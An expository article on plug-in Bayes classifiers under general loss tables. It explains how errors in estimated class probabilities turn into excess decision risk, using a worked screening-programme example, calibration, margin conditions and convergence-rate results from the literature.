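# Plug-in Bayes classifiers under general losses: how errors in estimated class probabilities become decision risk

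## Probabilities, losses and the plug-in rule

A plug-in Bayes classifier uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that a case belongs to each of several classes. It then treats those estimates as the true probabilities and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. A bank can use this procedure to decide whether to block a card payment, and a clinic can use it to decide whether to order a biopsy. The procedure would be optimal if the probabilities were correct, but in practice they come from a model trained on limited data and are wrong to some degree. How much worse this makes the decisions depends heavily on the losses, because an error in a probability does harm only when it changes the action.

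### The posterior and the loss table

Each case has features, written x, which are whatever the decision maker can observe beforehand: a patient's age and blood results, say, or the amount and location of a payment. It also has a true class y, which comes to light later, if ever. Features seldom settle the class. Two patients with identical records may differ in whether they have cancer, so the most that anyone can extract from x is a probability for each class. This is the posterior,

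η_y(x) = P(Y = y | X = x),

where X and Y stand for the features and the class of a random case from the population. With two classes, numbered 0 and 1, a single number is enough, and η(x) without a subscript means the probability of class 1. The base rate, P(Y = 1), is the share of class 1 in the whole population, whatever the features.

A decision also depends on the loss table, which gives the loss L(y, a) of taking action a when the true class is y, for every pair of class and action. Losses need not be monetary. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Actions often share their names with the classes ("treat this patient as ill"), but they don't have to, and there may be more actions than classes.

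Elkan asks that a two-class loss table assign a higher loss to the wrong label than to the right one, for each true class. If a table breaks this condition for only one of the two classes, the same action is best for every case, and choosing it doesn't require a probability.

### The two-class threshold

Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Action 1 treats the case as class 1, and action 0 treats it as class 0. Taking action 1 on a case of class 0 is a false alarm, with cost F. Taking action 0 on a case of class 1 is a miss, with cost M. For a case with posterior η, action 1 goes wrong with probability 1 − η and action 0 with probability η, so the expected losses are

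- (1 − η) F for action 1,
- η M for action 0.

Action 1 is at least as good when (1 − η) F ≤ η M. Collecting the terms in η gives F ≤ η (F + M), and hence

η ≥ t* = F / (F + M).

The decision threshold t* is the probability at which the two actions have equal expected loss, so either action is optimal there. When both errors have the same loss, t* is 0.5 and the rule picks the more likely class. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, t* is 0.1, whether losses are measured in dollars or days in hospital.

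If correct decisions carry losses or gains of their own, the same steps lead to the same formula, with differences in place of F and M:

F = L(0, 1) − L(0, 0) and M = L(1, 0) − L(1, 1).

Here F is the extra loss from taking action 1 on a case of class 0, and M is the extra loss from taking action 0 on a case of class 1.

Elkan stresses that it can be rational to act as if the less probable class were true, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In his illustrative figures, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys a customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount v, while approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of v. With fraud as class 1 and refusal as action 1, F is 20 + 0.02v and M is 20 + v. Because these losses depend on v,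 the threshold differs between payments. It is about 0.40 for a payment of $10 and below 0.04 for a payment of $1,000, so the bank should refuse the larger payment on a 4 percent chance of fraud.

### Any number of classes and actions

With more classes or more actions there is no single threshold to compare against, but the reasoning carries over. The conditional risk of action a, for a case with features x, is its expected loss under the posterior:

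r(a, x) = Σ_y η_y(x) L(y, a).

The Bayes rule takes the action with the lowest conditional risk,

h*(x) = argmin_a r(a, x),

where "argmin" stands for the action at which the minimum occurs. Abstaining fits in as one more action with its own losses.

No rule does better, as a short proof shows. The risk of a decision rule h is its expected loss over the population, R(h) = E[L(Y, h(X))]. Averaging over the classes first, with the features held fixed, gives R(h) = E[r(h(X), X)]. A rule can choose its action separately for each x, so a rule that minimises r at every x also minimises the average. Choosing between actions at random doesn't help, since the conditional risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the risks of its actions and can't fall below the smallest of them.

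Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, concludes from this argument that the posterior is all a decision maker needs to keep from the features. Two cases with the same posterior and the same losses call for the same action, even if their features differ. This result applies to decision makers who want to minimize average loss. For someone who instead wants a limit on the loss that holds with, say, 95 percent probability, Simeone shows that a suitably chosen set of plausible classes is enough to act on.

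### Changes to the table that change no decision

Many different loss tables lead to the same decisions. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes only the unit. Adding a constant to all the losses for one true class, and a different constant to those for another, also leaves every decision unchanged.

To see why, replace each L(y, a) by L(y, a) + k_y, where k_y depends on the true class and not on the action. The conditional risk of action a becomes

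r(a, x) + Σ_y k_y η_y(x).

The added term is the same for every action, so it does not change the ranking of the actions, whether the probabilities are true or estimated. Averaged over the population, the change adds Σ_y k_y P(Y = y) to the risk of every rule, so differences in risk between rules do not change either.

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the two-class version and use it to simplify loss tables. Subtracting L(0, 0) from both losses of class 0, and L(1, 1) from both losses of class 1, always produces a table in which correct decisions have zero loss, so the simple threshold formula can assume this without loss of generality. Elkan had noted the weaker fact that adding one constant to the entire table does not change the decisions.

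The German credit dataset, a collection of loan applicants that researchers use to test classifiers, comes with a cost table in which approving a defaulter costs 5, refusing someone who would repay costs 1, and both correct decisions cost 0. Elkan calls this table incorrect because a refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so the two refusal entries should be equal. If the bank approves one good and one bad applicant and refuses one of each, it gains 1 and loses 5, so its assets fall by 4. If it lends to four people who all repay, its assets rise by 4. The two outcomes differ by 8, but the published table gives them total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

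Elkan's objection to the accounting is right, but the published table still leads to the right decisions. A consistent table has losses of 0 for both refusals, 5 for a default and −1 for a repaid loan. It differs from the published table only in subtracting 1 from both losses for applicants who would repay. Under either table, the bank should refuse when the probability of default is at least 1/6. The tables give different comparisons of total loss only when the groups compared contain different numbers of applicants who would repay, as in Elkan's scenarios.

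### Putting an estimate in place of the posterior

Nobody knows the true posterior in a real application. What people have is an estimated posterior, η̂, from a trained model. The plug-in rule is the Bayes rule with this estimate in the posterior's place:

ĥ(x) = argmin_a Σ_y η̂_y(x) L(y, a).

With two classes, the plug-in rule takes action 1 whenever η̂(x) ≥ t*. The threshold is the same as before because it depends only on the loss table. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) explains that, in general, once the form of the optimal rule is known, one can build a classifier by inserting estimated class probabilities into the formula for the conditional risk.

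The price of using an estimate is the excess risk,

R(ĥ) − R(h*),

which is never negative. Many papers call it regret, as Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues do in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025). The benchmark here is the best use of the same features, which is a long way from perfect foresight. The Bayes rule makes mistakes too, and no improvement in the estimate can remove them.

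A hypothetical screening programme must decide whether to recall each person for a second test or send them home. Recalling a healthy person (a false alarm) has a loss of 1, and sending an ill person home (a miss) has a loss of 9, so the threshold is t* = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. The features divide people into four groups, and a model has estimated the probability of illness in each.

| Group | Share of people | True probability | Expected loss if recalled | Expected loss if sent home | Bayes decision | Estimate | Plug-in decision |
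|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.18 | Send home | 0.05 | Send home |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.35 | Recall | 0.08 | Send home |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.70 | Recall | 0.45 | Recall |
| D | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 7.20 | Recall | 0.95 | Recall |

Recalling a member of group B is a false alarm with probability 0.85, for an expected loss of 0.85. Sending that person home is a miss with probability 0.15, for an expected loss of 9 × 0.15 = 1.35. The Bayes rule therefore recalls everyone in the group, although 85 percent are healthy. The model estimates their probability of illness at 0.08, below the threshold, so the plug-in rule sends them home.

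All four estimates are wrong, but only the one for group B leads to a wrong decision. The estimates for groups C and D are each off by 0.15, about twice the error in group B, yet they lie on the same side of the 0.1 threshold as the true probabilities. The wrong decision for group B raises the programme's average loss from 0.46 per person, the lowest possible, to 0.61.

### Calibration

An estimated posterior is hard to check because the true η(x) is never observable for a single case. A person turns out to be ill or healthy, and either outcome is consistent with an estimate of 0.3. Frequencies in groups are easier to check. Estimates are calibrated if, among cases with the same estimated probability, the outcome occurs with that frequency. For example, 80 percent of the people with an estimate of 0.8 should be ill.

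The calibration curve records how the frequencies actually run. Perez-Lebel and colleagues define it as

c(p) = E[Y | η̂(X) = p],

which, for a class coded as 0 or 1, is the share of class 1 among cases with estimate p. A model is calibrated when c(p) = p for every p that occurs. With more than two classes the estimate is a list of probabilities, and the corresponding condition, in Simeone's version, is that among all cases with the same list the class frequencies match the list.

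Each group in the screening example has a different estimate, so the table gives the curve directly: c(0.05) = 0.02, c(0.08) = 0.15, c(0.45) = 0.30 and c(0.95) = 0.80. The model's estimated risk of illness is too high in groups A, C and D and too low in group B.

In general, though, people with quite different true probabilities can share an estimate, and c(p) is then the average of η(x) among them. This means that a calibrated model may still be very uninformative. Simeone gives the extreme case, a predictor that ignores the features and issues the base rate for everyone. In the screening programme the base rate is

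0.50 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.14.

A model that outputs 0.14 for every person is perfectly calibrated, since 14 percent of the population is ill, but it is nearly useless. Because 0.14 exceeds the threshold, the plug-in rule recalls everybody, including the half of the population whose true risk is 2 percent. The average loss is 0.86, compared with 0.61 for the miscalibrated model in the table.

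So calibration alone doesn't make a model good for decisions. But as Simeone explains, it does guarantee that acting on the estimate is the best available policy for someone who sees only that estimate. Someone using the base-rate predictor can only recall everyone or send everyone home. Sending everyone home would have an expected loss of 9 × 0.14 = 1.26 per person, and the plug-in rule correctly recalls everyone instead.

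Calibration also makes the calculated expected losses match the actual losses on average. With the base-rate predictor, the calculated and actual losses from recalling everyone are both 0.86. In group B, the miscalibrated model gives an expected loss of 9 × 0.08 = 0.72 from sending people home, but the actual loss is 1.35. A manager who used the model's estimate to budget for treatment would be short by almost half the amount needed.

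### Where the method came from and why people use it

The early work was about machines that read printed characters. Worn print and electrical noise corrupt the input, so a machine will misread some characters, and its designers may prefer that it reject the doubtful ones. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory. His system minimises expected risk, using preset weights that measure the consequences of each decision. As an alternative, he considered minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. Franc and colleagues credit the 1970 paper with the model that assigns an explicit loss to rejecting a case.

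When Elkan's paper appeared, most machine learning algorithms were designed to maximize accuracy, which implied a threshold of 0.5. The usual way to account for unequal costs was to change the mix of classes in the training data, and Elkan proved the correct formula for doing so. To make a classifier with a built-in threshold of 0.5 behave as if the threshold were t*, one multiplies the number of class 0 examples by t* / (1 − t*). For the screening programme that factor is 1/9. From a sample of 1,000 people, 140 of them ill, the programme would keep all the ill people and about 96 of the 860 healthy ones.

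Elkan proved the formula but advised against relying on it. He argued that changing the balance of examples has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. A Bayesian method, for example, models each class separately, so changing the balance changes only its estimate of the base rate. He recommended training on the data as they are and then computing the best decision from the estimated probabilities, which is the plug-in rule.

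With the plug-in rule, the same probability estimates can be used with many loss tables. Suppose the screening programme finds a cheaper treatment for late diagnoses, and the loss for a miss falls from 9 to 3. Rebalancing would require drawing a new sample, now keeping a third of the healthy people, and training the model again. The plug-in rule only requires changing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.25. With the same four estimates, the programme then recalls only groups C and D, which happens to match the Bayes decision for every group. According to Perez-Lebel and colleagues, this flexibility matters most when the losses are unknown at training time or change later, when the model is too expensive to retrain, or when its users can reach it only through a programming interface. Large pre-trained models often fit the last two descriptions.

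This flexibility requires good estimates near whichever threshold is used. Training with a proper loss, whose expected value is lowest at the true probability, at least targets the posterior itself rather than a single threshold. Ling and Sheng point out that some algorithms, such as the decision-tree program C4.5, are instead designed to predict the right class and may estimate its probability poorly. Good decisions at one threshold are also weak evidence of good decisions at another. The screening model's estimates give the Bayes decision in all four groups when both errors have equal loss, so that t* is 0.5, but they give the wrong decision for 30 percent of the people when t* is 0.1.

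## How an error in the posterior becomes excess risk

When an error in the estimated posterior changes an action, as it did for group B in the screening programme, the excess risk depends on how far the true probability lies from the threshold. An exact formula gives this excess risk when there are two classes and two actions. With more classes or actions, the excess risk is at most the size of the error times a constant taken from the loss table.

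### The cost of a wrong decision

As before, F is the extra loss from a false alarm and M the extra loss from a miss. For a case with posterior η, the conditional risk of action 1 minus that of action 0 is

(1 − η) F − η M = F − η (F + M) = (F + M)(t* − η).

The last step uses F = (F + M) t*, which is the definition of the threshold rearranged. The difference is negative when η is above the threshold and positive when it is below. Either way, taking the worse action adds (F + M) |η − t*| to the expected loss. This excess is zero at the threshold and grows linearly with the distance from it.

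In the screening programme, F + M is 10. Group B's true probability is 0.05 above the threshold, so sending a member home raises the expected loss by 0.5. For a member of group D, whose probability is 0.70 above the threshold, the same mistake would raise it by 7.

The plug-in rule pays this amount wherever its action differs from the Bayes action, and pays nothing extra elsewhere. Averaging over the population gives the excess-risk identity:

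R(ĥ) − R(h*) = (F + M) E[ |η(X) − t*| · 1{ĥ(X) ≠ h*(X)} ].

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the average is over all cases, and cases where the two rules agree contribute zero. The estimate η̂ affects the right-hand side only by determining where the rules agree.

When both errors have a loss of 1, a wrong decision has an excess risk of |2η − 1|. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) derives this version case by case. Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2015), in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, use the version for unequal losses, scaled so that F + M = 1.

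### From the cost to the estimation error

Nobody can compute the identity in practice, because it contains the true posterior and the Bayes decisions. It does lead to a bound in terms of the estimation error. If the two rules disagree about a case, one of η and η̂ is on each side of the threshold, so t* lies between them and

|η̂ − η| = |η̂ − t*| + |t* − η|.

The error is therefore at least as large as the distance |η − t*|. Putting the error in place of the distance gives

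R(ĥ) − R(h*) ≤ (F + M) E[ |η̂(X) − η(X)| · 1{ĥ(X) ≠ h*(X)} ] ≤ (F + M) E|η̂(X) − η(X)|.

The second inequality also includes the errors in cases where the rules agree, which loosens the bound but removes the need to know where the rules disagree. In *Plug-in Classification Rules and Histogram Classifiers*, Nowak (2007) proves the result for equal costs, where the factor F + M is 2. He remarks that the plug-in method solves a harder problem than necessary because it estimates a whole function, when the decision requires only the places where that function crosses one level.

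The costs enter the final bound only through the factor F + M. Kotłowski and Dembczyński point out that when this sum is fixed, changing the costs moves the threshold but does not affect the estimate or the bound. A small average error in the estimate therefore limits the excess risk for every pair of costs with that sum.

The table applies both results to the screening programme. Each entry in the last two columns is weighted by the group's share of the population, so each column sums to an average per person.

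| Group | Share | True probability | Estimate | Error | Excess risk | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.210 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.225 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 |
| All | 1.00 | | | | 0.15 | 0.660 |

The excess risk is 0.15 (0.61 minus 0.46), and all of it comes from group B, the only group on which the rules disagree. The bound over the whole population is 0.66, more than four times the excess risk. Restricting the bound to group B lowers it to 0.21.

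The remaining 0.06 comes from the distance between group B's estimate and the threshold. The estimate of 0.08 is 0.02 below the recall threshold, and 10 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.06. If the estimate had been zero, the programme would have sent the same people home and the excess risk would still have been 0.15, but the bound for the group would have risen to 0.45. If the estimate had been just under 0.1, the bound would have been only slightly above 0.15, so no constant smaller than F + M would work for every problem.

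If both errors have a loss of 1 instead, the same estimates lead to no wrong decisions, so the excess risk is zero, while the bound over all cases is 2 × 0.066 = 0.132. The average error is the same in both calculations, but whether it creates excess risk depends on where the threshold lies. Conditions on how many cases lie near the threshold can make the bound much tighter.

### The bound for any loss table

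With several classes or several actions there may be no single threshold, so the proof has to compare actions directly. Fix a case with features x. Let â be the plug-in action and a* the Bayes action, and write

d_y = L(y, â) − L(y, a*)

for the extra loss from taking â when the true class is y. Some of these differences may be negative, since the Bayes action is best on average and can still turn out worse for a particular class. The excess conditional risk is their average under the true posterior:

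r(â, x) − r(a*, x) = Σ_y η_y d_y.

Adding and subtracting the estimate splits this into two sums:

Σ_y η_y d_y = Σ_y (η_y − η̂_y) d_y + Σ_y η̂_y d_y.

The last sum is the amount by which â looks worse than a* to someone who believes the estimate. The plug-in rule chose â because it has the lowest expected loss under that estimate, so the sum can't be positive. Dropping it leaves

r(â, x) − r(a*, x) ≤ Σ_y (η_y − η̂_y) d_y.

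The true and the estimated probabilities each add up to 1, so the errors η_y − η̂_y add up to zero. Subtracting the same constant from every d_y therefore leaves the sum unchanged. A good choice is the midpoint between the largest and the smallest d_y, because then no difference is further from zero than half their spread, S = max d_y − min d_y. This gives

r(â, x) − r(a*, x) ≤ ½ S Σ_y |η̂_y(x) − η_y(x)|.

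The sum on the right is the L1 error, the total of the absolute errors over all classes. When the two actions are the same, every d_y is zero and so is the bound. Replacing S with the largest spread for any pair of actions and then averaging over x gives a bound on the excess risk of the whole rule.

The two-class result is a special case. If the plug-in rule wrongly takes action 0, then d_1 = M and d_0 = −F, so the spread is F + M. The L1 error is 2|η̂ − η|, because an estimate that is too low for one class is too high for the other by the same amount. Half the spread times the L1 error is (F + M) |η̂ − η|, as before.

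Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints*, prove a similar theorem, but they bound the excess risk by the largest entry in the loss table times the mean L1 error. They also add and subtract the estimate, but then bound each |d_y| separately and don't use the cancellation of the errors. If all losses are non-negative, every d_y lies between minus and plus the largest loss, so half the spread is never larger than their constant.

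In the screening programme the constants are 5 and 9, and the mean L1 error is 2 × 0.066 = 0.132, so the bounds are 0.66 and 1.19. Taking the wrong action for every person would give an excess risk of 1.20, so the second bound rules out almost nothing here. Changes to the largest loss can also raise the second bound without affecting any decision. Adding 100 to both losses for healthy people leaves every d_y unchanged but raises that bound to 101 × 0.132, or about 13.

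Narasimhan and colleagues wanted to show that their learning methods approach the best possible performance as the training data grow, and any finite constant is enough for that. Ramaswamy, Narasimhan and Agarwal (2018), in *Consistent Classification Algorithms for Multi-class Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics*, likewise note that, for any table of gains, the plug-in rule converges to the optimum if the mean L1 error goes to zero. The size of the constant matters to someone who has a particular loss table and wants to know how much an error of a given size could increase the risk.

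Half the spread can also be much smaller than the largest loss when the actions are ordered. Suppose a clinic grades an illness from 1 to 5 and the loss is the number of grades by which it is wrong. The largest loss is 4, but if the plug-in grade is one away from the Bayes grade, every d_y is 1 or −1. Half the spread is then 1, so the bound for that patient equals the L1 error.

For plain misclassification, where every error has a loss of 1, the two constants are both 1. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) extends this case to other measures of error in the estimated probabilities and links those measures to the loss that a model minimises in training. One version of the bound is twice the largest error in any single class probability. If no class probability is off by more than 0.01, the plug-in rule's error rate is at most 0.02 above the minimum, however many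 classes there are.

The proof does not require actions to correspond to classes, so it also covers loss tables in which abstaining is an action. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) studies classifiers that can return a set of classes, such as "influenza or a cold", and also bounds their regret by the L1 error.

### When the error is random

So far the estimate for each group has been a fixed number. In reality it depends on which cases happened to be in the training data, and another sample would have produced another estimate. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, asked how this randomness affects decisions. Averaged over possible training samples, the excess risk for a case with posterior η is

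(F + M) |η − t*| × P(ĥ ≠ h*).

The first factor is fixed, so the training method matters only through the probability of a wrong decision. Friedman worked with equal costs and approximated the distribution of the estimate by a normal distribution, which he thought reasonable because many methods compute their estimates by some kind of averaging. If the estimate has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the true probability is above the threshold, then

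P(ĥ ≠ h*) = Φ((t* − μ) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When the true probability is below the threshold, μ and t* change places. The true probability itself appears nowhere in the formula, except that it decides which of the two versions applies.

For group B, where the true probability is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.1, a wrong decision adds 0.5 to each member's expected loss, or 0.15 when averaged over the whole population. The table shows the results under several assumptions about the estimate. Its third column gives the root-mean-square error, a standard measure of how accurate an estimate is as a probability.

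| Mean of estimate | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error | Chance of a wrong decision | Average excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.16 | 0.024 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.112 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.073 | 0.84 | 0.126 |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.086 | 0.66 | 0.098 |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.122 | 0.58 | 0.087 |

An unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 0.05 leads to the wrong decision about 16 percent of the time. An estimate that is too high by 0.10 on average is much less accurate as a probability, but it almost never leads to the wrong decision, because the bias moves it away from the threshold.

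The last three rows have a mean of 0.08, on the wrong side of the threshold, and here noise helps. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the decision is wrong about 66 percent of the time. Doubling the noise reduces this to 58 percent, because more of the estimates land above 0.1 by luck. Reducing the noise to 0.02 makes the estimate more accurate and raises the chance of a wrong decision to 84 percent. With no noise at all, the programme would send everyone in the group home. (A normal distribution also produces some estimates below zero, but raising them to zero would change no decision.)

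Bias and variance therefore combine differently for decisions than for probabilities. The mean squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, so reducing either one always helps. For decisions, Friedman found that the effect of variance depends on which side of the threshold the mean estimate falls. He used this to explain why methods that average many models to reduce variance have a mixed record. Averaging improves decisions where the mean estimate is on the correct side and makes them worse where it is not.

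Researchers have disagreed about how to define bias and variance for classification errors. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* finds significant shortcomings in several earlier proposals, including Friedman's, and *On Bias Plus Variance* offers a correction to help explain his counterintuitive result. The figures in the table follow from the excess-risk identity and the assumed distribution of the estimate, so they don't depend on how this disagreement is resolved.

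### Estimates pulled towards the average

Friedman tested his reasoning on the nearest-neighbour method, which estimates a case's probability as the share of class 1 among the k most similar training cases. A large k reduces the noise, but it also includes less similar cases, which pulls every estimate towards the overall share of class 1. In his simulation each case had 20 features, but only one determined the class, which was 1 if that feature was at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A perfect rule would therefore make no errors, so the whole error rate was excess risk.

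With equal numbers in both classes, increasing the training sample from 100 to 12,800 cases only halved the mean squared error of the probabilities, from 0.165 to 0.083, while the classification error fell from 0.165 to 0.013. At the larger sample size, the best number of neighbours (k) was 17 for estimating probabilities and 7,953 for classifying. Averaging over 7,953 neighbours made the probabilities very inaccurate by pulling them towards 0.5, but because the threshold was also 0.5, they stayed on the correct side of it on average.

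The advantage disappeared when class 1 was three times as common as class 0. Estimates now moved towards 0.75, which pushed many of those for class 0 cases above 0.5. With 12,800 training cases the error rate was still 0.105, and the best k was only 9. Subtracting 0.25 from every estimate before applying the threshold cut the error rate to 0.016. But the right correction depends on the problem. In another of Friedman's simulations with 20 features, the best amount to subtract was between 0.025 and 0.05, and subtracting 0.25 was worse than making no correction. He chose all these examples for their simplicity and warned that the gains might differ on real problems.

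The same mechanism operates at other thresholds. Suppose the screening programme had a model whose estimates all lay 60 percent of the way from the true probability to the base rate of 0.14. They would be 0.092, 0.144, 0.204 and 0.404 for groups A to D. The average error would be 0.072, slightly more than the 0.066 of the original model, but all four decisions would be right and the excess risk would be zero. If the estimates lay two-thirds of the way to the base rate, group A's would reach the threshold of 0.1. The programme would then unnecessarily recall group A, which is half of the population, at an excess risk of 10 × 0.50 × 0.08 = 0.40.

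## Why the excess risk can be much smaller than the error

Suppose an estimate is off by 0.05 for every case. The excess risk can reach the full linear bound, (F + M) × 0.05, only if almost every case has a true probability about 0.05 from the threshold. In most populations the true probabilities are more spread out, so the error changes the action in a small share of cases, and in those cases the wrong action adds little expected loss. An assumption about how many cases lie near the threshold gives a much smaller bound.

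### The margin condition

The margin condition limits the share of cases whose posterior is close to the threshold:

P(0 < |η(X) − t*| ≤ s) ≤ C s^α for every s > 0,

where C and α are constants. Cases exactly at the threshold don't count, because either action is optimal for them. Döring, Györfi and Walk, in *Exact rate of convergence of kernel-based classification rule*, credit the condition to Mammen and Tsybakov, who stated it for equal costs, where t* is 0.5.

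The exponent α describes how quickly cases thin out towards the threshold. With α = 0 and C = 1, the inequality holds for any distribution. With α = 1, the upper bound on the share of cases in the band is proportional to the band's width. For example, if posteriors are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a share 2s of the cases lies within s of a threshold of 0.5. Döring and his co-authors prove that α = 1 holds under fairly mild conditions: the features have a bounded density, the boundary between the two actions has a finite surface area, and the posterior moves away from the threshold at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary.

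In the most favourable case, no posterior lies within some fixed distance of the threshold. Researchers write this gap condition as α = ∞. The screening programme has such a gap, since the posterior closest to its threshold of 0.1 is group B's, at 0.15. Any model with an error below 0.05 in every group would make the Bayes decision for everyone and have zero excess risk.

### A bound with a higher power of the error

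Suppose that |η̂(x) − η(x)| ≤ ε for every x. As in the proof of the linear bound, t* lies between η and η̂ wherever the two rules disagree, so η is within ε of t*. A wrong decision therefore adds at most (F + M) ε to the expected loss. By the margin condition, the wrong decisions that add anything make up at most a share C ε^α of all cases. Multiplying the two gives

R(ĥ) − R(h*) ≤ (F + M) C ε^(1+α).

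Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) prove this in *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers* for equal costs, where F + M = 2. The same argument works at any threshold. Setting α = 0 and C = 1 recovers the linear bound.

If F + M = 10, C = 1, α = 1 and ε = 0.05, at most 5 percent of cases lie within 0.05 of the threshold. A wrong decision on any of them adds at most 0.5 to that case's expected loss, so the excess risk is at most 0.025. The linear bound is 0.5, twenty times as large. Halving the error to 0.025 halves the linear bound but reduces the new bound to a quarter of its value, 0.00625.

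Even 0.025 is pessimistic, because the excess risk is that high only if all of the 5 percent lie at the edge of the band. If they were spread evenly across it, their average distance from the threshold would be 0.025, and deciding all of them wrongly would give an excess risk of 0.0125.

Audibert and Tsybakov also give a bound that needs only the mean squared error, a weaker requirement than a limit on the error in every case. For any distance s > 0, wrong decisions on cases within s of the threshold add at most (F + M) C s^(1+α) to the excess risk. A wrong decision on a case further away requires an estimation error greater than s, and such an error is smaller than its square divided by s. Those cases together therefore add at most (F + M) times the mean squared error, divided by s. The best choice of s makes the total bound proportional to the mean squared error raised to the power (1+α)/(2+α).

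With the same constants and a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the best s is about 0.11 and the bound is 0.35, only a modest improvement on 0.5. The average error can be small even when a few errors are large, and large errors can change decisions far from the threshold, where a wrong decision adds more risk.

### How fast the excess risk falls with more data

Audibert and Tsybakov showed that excess risk can fall faster than 1/n, where n is the number of training cases, and that plug-in rules do not generally converge more slowly than empirical risk minimisation, which searches a set of decision rules for the one with the lowest loss on the training data. Earlier results had suggested otherwise on both points. Without a margin condition, the guaranteed excess risk of plug-in rules fell more slowly than n^(−1/2), and much more slowly when there were many features. Empirical risk minimisation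 could reach n^(−1/2) if the boundary between the actions was simple enough, and with a margin condition it could come close to 1/n.

Besides the margin condition, they make two assumptions. The first is that the posterior is smooth to a degree β. For β up to 1, the posteriors at two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between the points raised to the power β. For larger β, a Taylor polynomial around each point must approximate the posterior to that accuracy. With β = 2, roughly speaking, the slope of the posterior can change only at a limited rate. The second is that the density of the features stays between two positive constants wherever cases occur, and that this region has no extremely thin spikes, so every new case has training cases nearby.

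Their estimator fits a polynomial to the training cases around each new case. With d features, its typical error is of order n^(−β/(2β+d)), and errors much larger than this are exponentially rare. To bound the excess risk, they sort cases into bands, each reaching twice as far from the threshold as the one before. From one band to the next, the cost of a mistake doubles and the margin condition allows 2^α times as many cases. But the chance of an error large enough to cause a mistake falls so quickly that the bands nearest the threshold dominate. The excess risk is at most a constant times

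n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)),

which is the typical error raised to the power 1 + α.

For β = 2, d = 2 and α = 1, the exponent for the excess risk is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 2/3, while the exponent for the typical error is 1/3. Ignoring constants, we need 1,000 times as much data to reduce the typical error tenfold, but only about 32 times as much to do the same for the excess risk.

Audibert and Tsybakov also prove a matching lower bound. When αβ ≤ d, as in this example, no classifier can guarantee a faster rate for all the distributions that meet their assumptions. If the density assumption is relaxed so that the density of the features may fall towards zero, the best possible exponent becomes β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d), which is 1/2 in the example and is always below 1.

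Under the stronger density assumption, the excess risk falls faster than 1/n when (α − 1)β > d. The paper's text gives the condition as αβ > d, which is too weak, because β = 2, d = 2 and α = 1.5 satisfy it but give an exponent of only 5/6. Rates faster than 1/n are rare because a smooth posterior moves away from the threshold gradually, which tends to leave many cases close to it. The paper proves that such rates are impossible if the posterior crosses the threshold in the interior of the region where cases occur. In the paper's example, the posterior touches 0.5 at one point and lies below it everywhere else, so a single action is optimal for every case.

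If no case has a posterior probability within some fixed distance of the threshold, the excess risk can fall exponentially in n. Since the posterior is continuous, such a gap generally requires an empty region of the feature space between the cases where one action is optimal and those where the other is.

These results do not show that plug-in rules are better than empirical risk minimisation in general. Audibert and Tsybakov stress that the usual analyses of the two methods start from different assumptions, a smooth posterior for plug-in rules and a simple boundary for empirical risk minimisation, and that neither assumption implies the other. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, recently established the optimal rate under one version of the second assumption, that the Bayes rule belongs to a known class of rules with finite VC dimension, a standard measure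 of how flexible a class is. In the notation used here, the optimal exponent is (1+α)/(2+α), and their proof removes a logarithmic factor that had separated the upper and lower bounds for twenty years. The exponent is again 2/3 for α = 1 and stays below 1 however large α is, but it doesn't depend on the number of features or the smoothness of the posterior.

### Why decisions are easier to learn than probabilities

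Döring and his co-authors describe classification as easier than estimating the posterior, because only the posterior's behaviour near the threshold determines how fast the excess risk falls. *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Zhang, Shi and Zhou, 2025) compares the excess risk of decisions under equal costs with the excess logarithmic loss, where the logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. A stronger margin condition makes the excess decision risk fall faster but, in general, does not do the same for the excess logarithmic loss.

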